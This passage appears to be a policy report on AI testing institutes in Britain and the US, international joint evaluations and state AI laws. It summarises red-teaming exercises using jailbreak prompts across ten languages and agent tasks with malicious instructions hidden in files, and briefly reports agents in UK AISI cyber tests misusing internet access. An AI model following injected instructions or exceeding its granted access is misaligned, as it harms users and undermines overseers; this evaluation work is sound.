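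Access returned in October. The Telegraph reported the American reversal on the 11th, 17 days after Politico's story, and AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed it the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

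The 17-day figure is counted from the date of a newspaper story. The gap for Mythos 5.1 began on 1 September, so it lasted at least 40 days. It may have lasted longer, because the only model Narayan named as under test was Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. The institute may also have missed early access to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. But The Indian Express reports that ministers never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1.

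The institute kept its staff, its money and its freedom to publish. It released its comparison of Astra with earlier OpenAI models on 28 September, during the dispute. It could also test any model on general sale as an ordinary customer, but its findings would come too late to affect the launch. Mythos 5.1 never went on general sale, so the institute could not test it that way either.

The interruption was too short to show whether developers behave differently without the institute. A few models came out in those few weeks, and nobody has traced a fault in any of them to a missing British test. This is only weak evidence that the tests were unnecessary, because the kind of fault the institute looks for might take months to appear.

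Commentators drew different lessons from the exclusion. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called it "just the start" and thought it unserious to base British AI strategy on the institute for more than another two years. He argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a foreign institute's early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal counts against the bleakest version of his forecast, but the two years have hardly begun. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, the White House was delaying the examination of American models by the better-resourced institute.

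Outsiders may not notice the next such loss. In January 2026 Narayan was asked in a parliamentary question whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. His answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, was that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper, about a week after the launch.

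### Executive Order 14409 and CAISI's silence

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave three bodies, none of them CAISI, 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The three were the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

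Under the June order, a model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says developers may ask the government to assess a model against the threshold, and may give the government up to 30 days of access before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the government gets access before any other "trusted partner". The order therefore already contained the principle behind the September request to OpenAI and Anthropic.

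Developers' participation is formally voluntary. But the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign users only ten days after Trump signed the order, and any company considering declining would have known that. The five senators asked what legal authority officials had for requiring changes to models, including when officials raised the possibility of export controls if the company refused.

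On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) objected in a letter of 26 June. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models. He accepted the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise", but he wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together and asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

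The administration has not published any such instruction, so the evidence for it comes from unnamed officials. It is easier to check whether the centre stopped publishing its research. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that it had, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. There was at least one exception, a joint assessment with UK AISI in July of the Chinese model Kimi K3. One case doesn't establish a policy of reporting only on foreign models, but under such a policy the centre would be no check on American developers.

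Secrecy could also interrupt the process that led to the repairs of 2025. Budd notes that under the order, the director of the NSA decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, and a developer cannot act on results it never sees. The NSA may seldom withhold serious flaws, since government departments use these models too, but outsiders have no way to tell. By September, organisations on both the left and the right were asking the administration to release its AI security framework, which it had declined to make public, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

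Britain handled a much more alarming document differently. On 29 November UK AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The government published the letter the next day, and Burnham cited it before a parliamentary committee, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. But the institute published because Burnham asked it to, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. UK AISI has more freedom to publish than CAISSI in practice, but no firmer right to do so, since a prime minister who disliked the letter could have withheld it.

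### Directors, names and lines of command

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was the first of the two directors CAISI lost in 2026. He was out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Associated Press also reports that the government hired and fired the director within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, instead described a change of plan. According to a note on her article, an earlier version had said Burns would leave CAISI. It is therefore not entirely clear whether he had formally taken up the job.

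His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also served as acting director. A part-time leader can keep an office running but is less likely to start a dispute with the White House over a report or with a developer over access.

Changing the centre's name was just as easy. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he said that innovators would no longer be limited by "censorship and regulations". The centre's main role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, saw a bigger change, pointing to a new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Both can be right, since the centre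 kept testing models but also gained a reason to defend the companies that made them. The name changed again, to CAISSI, in autumn 2026.

British ministers have the same freedom. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute in a speech in Munich on 14 February 2025. He said its work would not change, but in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, his department announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle did not need a vote in Parliament to make these changes.

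CAISSI's staff were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. This fits CNA's earlier account of a plan to move three senior officials there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. CAISSI still formally belongs to the Commerce Department, so the people instructing it may not be the ones who answer for it, which makes the arrangement hard for Congress to examine.

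### The arguments for and against White House control

The administration's best argument is about security. A model that can break into computer networks is most dangerous in the weeks before defenders repair the flaws it can find. Sharing it during that time, even with a close ally, increases the risk that it leaks. In September the White House said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The NSA also knows things about attacks on networks that a civilian standards agency does not.

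Proximity to the president might also help CAISI. Some people told the Associated Press that it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI had little of either during the June decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. UK AISI is a good precedent, since part of its influence comes from having a senior official who also advises the prime minister.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He thought this overshadowed risks to privacy, civil rights and consumers. Safety testing also conflicts with Trump's aim for his new Super Intelligence Force, which is to keep America dominant in AI, and testers who answer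 to the same White House will know which results are welcome. Nobody has produced an altered finding, but people outside government could not easily detect one because the centre has stopped publishing.

The senators object on more commercial grounds, arguing that customers who cannot predict whether Washington will switch off an American model will turn to Chinese ones. They said that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. Share prices move for many reasons, so the figure proves little, but the argument about predictability is strong. It also appeals to people who care more about American competitiveness than about independent testing.

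The security argument justifies a short delay and the removal of technical details, but not a general halt to publication. UK AISI's April report on Mythos Preview contained no instructions for repeating the attacks. If American agencies need a head start, findings can still be published once it is over.

### Capture by industry

Regulatory capture is a different danger from political control, which can hurt a company as easily as help it. A body that depends on companies for access risks capture even if ministers don't interfere.

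There is plenty of evidence of closeness between UK AISI and the AI companies. The institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The announcement in which Kyle renamed the institute also included an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. In September 2026, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee raised the case of Matt Clifford, who chaired the government research agency ARIA and had a role with Anthropic. Clifford resigned, and Byrne asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and big technology companies. ARIA does not test models, so this case is better evidence about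 the people around the institute than about the institute itself.

In the United States, Oduro objected that CAISI had become "industry's primary point of contact" at the expense of academics and civil society. She traced the shift to the Biden years, when a planned working group on society and technology became one on safety and security. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might do that because it values good testing, or because it prefers one friendly federal tester to many state regulators.

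None of this shows that a tester softened a finding, and UK AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and Astra suggest the opposite, since a captured institute would probably not have published both. The American government removed a former Anthropic researcher from CAISI and cut off Anthropic's newest model three days after its launch, which looks even less like capture, at least by Anthropic.

Dependence on developers may still influence which questions testers ask, without leaving any trace in what they publish. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 soon after the institute had criticised Mythos 5. De Zoete's account suggests an innocent explanation, and there is no evidence that the two events are connected. But the institute's staff know that a developer could withhold a future model because of their criticism, and that the institute would have no legal recourse.

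Parliament is the obvious counterweight, but it has had trouble getting the institute's attention. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on 7 September that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had received a reply only that week, proposing a date in the parliamentary recess. The institute was probably just busy, but the delay looks bad when it is "in daily conversation" with the companies it tests.

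### What a law could protect

Reformers have four main proposals: a founding statute, a legal right of access to models, a duty to publish and a fixed term for the director. Each would protect against a different loss from 2026.

In the United States, only the founding statute has been proposed in a bill. Obernolte's bill and his discussion draft with Trahan both cover the centre, but neither has become law. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators' letters on publication and on the control of models are non-binding requests to the administration.

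In Britain, Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but the government had introduced no bill by December 2025, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). An MP asked in July 2025 whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers, and the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Asked about compulsory testing in October 2025, Narayan pointed to the institute's voluntary work with developers, according to Parallel Parliament. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that making access compulsory would still require legislation.

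| Proposal | Loss in 2026 that it addresses | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Renaming and informal change of command | No government bill | Obernolte's bill and a discussion draft, neither enacted |
| Right of access | Mythos 5.1 withheld from UK AISI | No government bill; testing stays voluntary | Voluntary under Order 14409 |
| Duty to publish | CAISI's silence | No government bill | Requested by Budd, "to the extent possible" |
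| Fixed-term director | Removal of Burns | No government bill | Not among the senators' requests |

A founding statute is the easiest of the four to pass, and perhaps the least powerful. It would stop a minister from renaming or redirecting the body just by announcing it, and give staff a written mandate to cite if asked to do other work. But it would not have kept Burns in his job or given UK AISI access to any models.

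A fixed term would have helped Burns if the law had also limited the grounds for dismissal. It would not have kept Fall, who resigned. Fixed terms also protect bad directors, which matters in a field where a leader's technical knowledge can become outdated in a year or two.

The duty to publish looks more promising, because it costs little and would have applied directly to CAISI's silence. But any sensible version would need an exemption for security, which a reluctant administration would stretch. Order 14409 already classifies both the tests and the threshold. A narrower duty would be harder to evade. It could require the body to publish the names of the models it tested, the dates, and whether the developer had fixed the problems the body found, while a congressional or parliamentary committee with security clearance reviewed the rest. In Britain, this would also end the refusal to give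 a running commentary.

A legal right of access would do the most for an institute's independence, because testers could publish criticism without fearing that they would lose access to the next model. At least one developer, Anthropic, might accept such a right as part of a wider law. When the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models in June, the company repeated its view that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Companies may well respond to compulsion by handing over only what the law lists. UK AISI would then have to weigh guaranteed minimum access against the extra help it now gets from friendly developers.

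The right would be most useful in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there in September. The US government could also still forbid an American company from handing over a model. Even in the EU, where the law is stronger, the cybersecurity agency ENISA needed months of talks to get Mythos 5. The Next Web reported that when ENISA began testing that model in September, it did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

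## Sharing tools, standards and test results between countries

Even an institute with guaranteed access to models has to pay for its own tests. Small bodies can reduce that cost by building tests together, using the same software and exchanging results. Ten governments have tried this through an international network since 2024. They have made more progress on common methods than on sharing findings about particular models.

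### What pooling saves

In an invented example, ten institutes each spend £2m building a suite of tests and £0.1m running it on a new model, for a total of £21m. If they built one suite together and each ran it, the total would be £2m plus ten times £0.1m, or £3m. Split equally, each would pay £0.3m instead of £2.1m.

The actual saving would be less than £18m, because some institutes would never have spent £2m on a test suite. In 2024 Canada had set aside C$50m over five years for its institute, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. A £2m suite would have used more than a third of one year's money. An institute of that size benefits from pooling mainly by getting a test it would otherwise have gone without.

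The example also assumes that all ten institutes want the same test and agree on what counts as passing. In a joint exercise described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), graders found some cases hard to classify as safe or unsafe, such as an AI agent sending someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

Translating the suite into other languages and checking that it still works adds a further cost. Pooling remains cheaper than working alone as long as this extra cost is below £1.8m per institute, so translation is unlikely to wipe out the saving. However, it can make the results harder to compare. In the exercise, translation errors sometimes broke the simulated tools that the agents needed.

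A shared test suite is harder to keep secret. Test questions lose much of their value once they are public, because developers may train later models on them, even by accident. If ten institutes use the same suite, it can leak from any of them, and a single leak makes it much less useful to all ten. Any mistake in the suite also affects all of them. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns of a research "monoculture" and argues that several institutes should scrutinise some results and methods independently.

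Finally, each institute would prefer somebody else to pay the £2m, and if they all wait for another to start, nobody builds the suite. If one rich institute wants the suite enough to build it alone, it spends £2.1m, the same as without pooling, and the other nine can run the tests for £0.1m each. This is still a good deal for everyone, but it leaves nine institutes dependent on one government's budget and priorities.

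### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's stated purpose was to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". At the launch, NIST announced more than $11m for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound made by AI.

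In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. Politics probably also played a part, since Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

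The members also give different reasons for cooperating. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents shared methods as a way to build trust in AI and help people adopt it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network may stay together because countries can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on why they should.

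The American wording makes it hard to imagine China joining, although Chinese developers make some of the most capable open-weight models. Yet researchers in China want some of the same things. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the results are comparable, and for more countries to have access to the tools. Zeng represents a Beijing safety institute and a university, and Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge.

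### Three joint testing exercises

By July 2025 the network had completed three joint exercises, each mainly an attempt to work out how institutes should test together. Its new name, adopted a few months later, partly described what the members were already doing.

| Exercise | Models | Material | Languages | Main result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Standard tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Several | Joint testing is feasible, but methods must match | Korea AISI |
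| Second | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | About 700 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Ten | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English | Vij and colleagues |
| Third, July 2025 (fraud and data leaks) | Two unnamed models | 156 agent tasks | Nine | Average pass rates of about 46% and 23% | Seah and colleagues |

The United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan led the first exercise, according to Korea AISI. It was a modest trial in which the institutes ran well-known public tests on Singapore's Moonshot software and Britain's Inspect.

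*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second. Members translated English prompts into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Some asked for help with a crime, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore's institute ran the tests. Each participating institute then checked the answers in one to three languages and compared its grades with those of an AI judge, a separate model that grades the answers.

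The results in other languages stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards, was weakest. In languages including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. A tester working only in English would have missed this. The main results came from a single run, and each language had few graders, so small differences between languages mean little.

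The third exercise tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which Seah and colleagues gave each agent simulated tools and three kinds of task. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others had a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent had to read, such as a file. The rest were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

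The average pass rates of 46% and 23% are a poor measure of how often these agents would cause harm, because an agent had to be competent as well as careful to pass. An agent failed if it refused an innocent task or could not use its tools, and execution failures affected about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. The pass rates do suggest that neither agent was ready to handle sensitive work unsupervised.

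The findings on AI judges matter more for small institutes, which need cheap ways to grade thousands of answers. Depending on the language, one judge's grades differed from the human graders' on 15 to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23 to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute working in one of those languages will need to budget for human graders too.

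UK AISI led the other part of the exercise, on cyberattacks. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This gave the Office, a regulator, practice at work it may later have to do under the AI Act.

The exercises are good evidence that pooling helps with languages, since few institutes could find qualified native speakers of ten languages on their own. The United States is not listed among the participants in the second or third exercise, so the help in those came from the other nine members.

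There is much less evidence that the exercises affected developers. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the second exercise but don't say which scored better, and Seah and colleagues withhold the names. This is reasonable in a study of methods, but outsiders can't link a poor result to a later fix.

### The guidance of 2026

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement about testing and five open questions. Most of the agreed points, such as giving each test a clear purpose and reporting uncertainty, were uncontroversial. The open questions were harder and included what evaluators should publish and what they should do first when money is short.

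Members have since tried to answer some of these questions, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. France's institute suggests starting from the decision a test will inform, and running light tests first to see whether a more expensive one is worthwhile. This is sensible advice for a body with little money, but a light test can miss a dangerous ability.

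In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with its first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is meant for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. A tester who keeps rewording questions until a model does well, then reports its score on those same questions, will probably overstate the model's ability. The guidance therefore suggests adjusting the test on 70 to 80% of the questions and reporting only the score on the rest. It also tells evaluators to check AI judges against human graders.

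The shared standard leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. UK AISI has produced its most important findings in these areas. The network plans to look at agents next. Starting with the simpler tests was probably wise, because ten governments had to agree on the text, but so far the standard covers the tests that matter least for the gravest risks.

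Good guidance also doesn't guarantee good practice. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) recommends cutting off internet access where a test doesn't need it. It appeared on 24 July, the day before agents in UK AISI's own cyber tests began misusing their internet access. UK AISI didn't clearly breach the guidance, which addressed models looking up answers and did not fully cover agents. But the institute, which coordinates the network, had evidently not thought hard enough about a risk that its own document touched on.

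This guidance could most plausibly influence developers through European rules. As the network points out in the guidance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Companies that sign the code take on that obligation, and the network can help define what a competent evaluation looks like.

### Inspect and the NIST framework

Inspect is UK AISI's open-source software for testing models. An evaluator chooses a set of tasks and connects a model. The software then sends the model the tasks, lets it use tools if necessary, grades the answers and keeps a log. It comes with many public tests. Another institute can run the same test with the same settings and compare the logs, which would be difficult if each institute had written its own software.

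The network's members used Inspect in their first joint exercise, and the 2026 guidance recommends it, along with Moonshot, to evaluators everywhere. Inspect is free to download, so it resembles the invented case in which one well-funded institute pays and the others benefit. A small institute can spend its money on writing good test questions instead of basic software.

Inspect's effect on what developers do is less clear. A developer that adopts it may test more consistently, and may reproduce an institute's finding faster because both can use the same files. But no developer seems to have publicly credited Inspect with a fix or a delayed release. On present evidence, its clearest effect is on the cost and quality of testing.

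NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, including banks and hospitals as well as developers like OpenAI. It has four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where the system will be used and whom it could harm), measure (test for those harms) and manage (decide what to do about them). In 2025, Texas gave companies a reason to follow it by passing an AI law that offers a legal defence to those that substantially comply with the framework's version for generative AI.

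A legal defence rewards a company for keeping records that it can show to a court, whether or not they reflect how it builds its products. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) similarly criticises ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, for certifying an organisation's procedures and documents rather than the behaviour of any system in use. NIST's framework has no certificate at all, so a company can say that it follows the framework without anyone having checked.

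Paperwork can still be useful, because an engineer who has to write down who might be harmed may notice a problem, and a regulator can later compare the written plan with what the company did. The framework has so far had a documented effect on law and probably one on paperwork. Its effect on conduct is unproven, as there appear to be no public cases in which following it led a frontier developer to change or drop a product.

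NIST has had clearer influence over the testers. The network based much of its July guidance on AI 800-2, a NIST draft about automated tests. CAISI has far less money than UK AISI, but its draft helped shape the advice that ten governments now give.

### What members share and what they withhold

Thurnherr's paper proposes rules for what Britain and the United States should share with the rest of the network. She sorts information into three groups, based on whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or misuse an existing one.

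| Default | Information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share | Standards, testing software, definitions of an incident, lessons about running an institute | Little risk to companies or security |
| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, risk forecasts, test results after a model's release | Could help attackers or annoy developers |
| Withhold, or share only with a trusted ally | Test results and model access before release, companies' technical secrets, reports of cyberattacks on developers | Could expose trade secrets or help rivals and thieves |

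Most of what the network has shared belongs to the first group, including Inspect, the joint guidance and the lists of agreed principles. The results of its joint exercises belong to the second, and the institutes made them safer to publish by hiding which model got which score.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's institute, allows somewhat more sharing. Testers could send jailbreak methods securely to the developer and to government bodies such as the network's members, but would give the public only a general description. They would keep weapons and cyberattack datasets out of public view and withhold a large share of ordinary test questions so that developers cannot train on them.

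The two proposals probably differ because Britain and the United States have more to lose than Canada. They get early access because companies trust them, and a leak from any of eight other governments could damage that trust. Canada would often be the one receiving information. Thurnherr acknowledges that goodwill would matter less if the British and American institutes could compel companies to hand over information.

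Under either proposal, the findings most likely to change a model's release are the hardest to share. Australia or Kenya may learn how to run a test years before learning that a particular model failed one, and by then the model is on sale. Bilateral sharing between close allies can help, as it did when Britain and the United States tested models together in 2024, but it doesn't help other countries. The White House's 2026 restrictions on CAISI have also made the United States a less dependable partner in such exchanges.

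### Everyday harms in poorer countries

Some critics think the network is sharing the wrong tests. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue that African views have had little influence on the global debate. They worry that a narrow focus on technical dangers will obscure harms Africans already face, such as faked recordings during elections, hate speech in ethnic conflicts and police use of facial recognition. Only 26.8% of the African states they cite data for had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

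They propose five remedies:

- policies that put the rights of the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security

Galdon Clavell and Magaard of the Eticas Foundation make a related argument, based largely on work in Latin America. Eticas audits AI systems, so it has an interest in more audits. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, but Eticas found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across the Global South in ten years. Eticas audited one system that scored 3.9 million children for risk of harm and found that, in practice, it detected poverty. The audit was complete by March 2020, but nobody released it.

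Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the obstacle is money and that expertise will grow once somebody pays for it. They say development banks and charities should therefore make independent evaluation a condition of funding any AI system. There is some support for this, since the Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the only full audit of this kind that Eticas could publish. But two of Eticas's three Latin American audits remain unreleased, so funders would also have to insist on publication.

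The network can partly answer this criticism. Its second and third exercises covered everyday harms such as privacy violations, fraud and leaked personal data, and both included Kiswahili. Kenya's team wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Stephanie Kasaon is listed as an author on the African paper and as a contributor to both exercises, so the network and its critics overlap. In February 2026, the members also agreed that evaluations should take different languages and cultures into account.

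This answers the criticism that the network cares only about extreme dangers, but not that it ignores systems already in use. The exercises tested general-purpose models on prompts and simulated tasks. They did not examine welfare or policing systems that make decisions about real people, and a benefits system may be unfair even if the model it uses refuses to commit fraud in Kiswahili.

An audit of that kind requires access to government records and authority over the agency that uses the system. The network has neither, so funders and national governments are better placed to require one. Tests in more African languages suit the network much better. The institutes have already shown that they can divide such work, and the shared software exists. The main remaining need is money for translators and human graders. Many small institutes can't afford this, but it costs little compared with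 building a new test suite.

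## How a state's law changes a product sold everywhere

The international network can recommend a test but cannot make a company run it. A state legislature can go further, because it can set conditions for doing business in its state. California set such conditions for frontier model developers in September 2025, when it enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. None of these states has authority over what a company sells in Texas or Japan, so their influence there depends on whether the company finds it easier to follow the same rules everywhere.

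### Comply everywhere, split the product or leave

A company facing a new rule in one state can comply everywhere, make a separate version for that state, or stop selling there. Its choice depends on what the state's market is worth and what each kind of compliance costs.

In a hypothetical example, a company earns $30 million a year in a state that regulates its product. Following the state's law everywhere would cost it $8 million, including any sales it loses elsewhere because the product has changed. Making a separate version for the state would cost $12 million, because the company would have to build, test and support two products. The company keeps $22 million if it complies everywhere, $18 million if it makes a separate version and nothing if it leaves the state. So it complies everywhere, and customers in other states also get the product that the state's law requires.

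| Invented case | Comply everywhere | Separate version | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market worth 30, separate version costs 12 | 22 | 18 | 0 | Comply everywhere |
| Market worth 30, separate version costs 3 | 22 | 27 | 0 | Separate version |
| Market worth 5, separate version costs 12 | −3 | −7 | 0 | Leave |
| Three states worth 5 each, same rule, one separate version for all costs 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | Comply everywhere |

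If a separate version for the state costs only 3, the company makes one, and the law has no effect outside the state. If instead the state's market is worth only 5, the company loses money whether it changes the product everywhere or only in the state, so it leaves.

The last row shows why it matters whether states copy one another's rules. None of the three small states could have made the company change its product alone, but together they are worth 15 to the company, and one change satisfies them all. If their rules differed so much that each state required a separate change costing 8, the total cost would be 24, and the company would do better to leave all three.

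Real companies can also ignore a rule and risk the penalty, so these sums only work where a state enforces its law.

### California's cars

The political scientist David Vogel called this pattern the "California effect" in his book *Trading Up* (1995). A rich place with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere, because outside producers have to meet its rules to sell there. Once they have paid to do so, they often ask their own governments to adopt the same rules, so that their local competitors have to pay too. Vogel found cases of this even though many people had feared that free trade would push governments to weaken their rules to attract business.

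The effect is named for California's limits on car exhaust emissions, which began in 1966, before the federal government set its own. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver. The Environmental Protection Agency must grant the waiver unless it finds a specific fault in the request, such as California having no compelling need for its own standards. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards as long as they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. More than a dozen states have adopted at least some of California's standards.

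California's emission rules were slow to affect cars sold nationally. For many years manufacturers made separate versions, known in the trade as "California cars" and "49-state cars". Making two versions became less attractive as more states copied California. In the late 1990s the manufacturers agreed to sell cleaner cars across the country, partly to keep more north-eastern states from adopting California's programme. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California on emission limits for the cars they sold nationwide, even though the federal government was loosening its own limits.

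That agreement is good evidence of a real effect, since the companies promised to do more than federal law was going to require. But California had always needed federal permission, and the federal government has twice tried to take it back. The first Trump administration withdrew part of the waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025 President Trump signed three congressional resolutions that revoked newer waivers, including the one for California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. The Senate's parliamentarian had advised that Congress could not revoke a waiver through its fast-track procedure for overturning regulations. California and ten other states sued the day Trump signed the resolutions.

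Carmakers plan their models years in advance, so a standard that may disappear after an election gives them less reason to redesign anything. The state AI laws don't depend on a waiver, but no federal statute protects them, and Congress could override them.

### Bradford's conditions applied to frontier models

The legal scholar Anu Bradford has explained why the European Union's rules spread in a similar way, in a 2012 article and her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She gives five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator must be capable of enforcing its rules, and the rules must be strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, usually consumers. Finally, the company must find it difficult or expensive to treat one market differently from the rest.

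California, New York and Illinois easily meet the condition on market size. About a fifth of Americans live there, and the three states produce about a quarter of the country's economic output, so a developer that sells subscriptions and business software could hardly stop selling there. California also has leverage that most markets lack, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there.

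A developer can move its headquarters, so the location of its customers matters more. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A developer that moved every employee to Texas would still have to comply if New Yorkers used its model. SB 53's reach is less clear. It has no express territorial limit, and California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. A company with customers but no staff in California might use that presumption to argue that SB 53 does not apply to it, but its sales there would probably weaken the argument.

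Open-weight models don't fit this condition well. A developer that gives its model away may earn little in any one state, so the market in the invented example might be worth 1 or 2 instead of 30. The developer would then lose little by ignoring the rule or leaving the state, and people there could still download copies from elsewhere.

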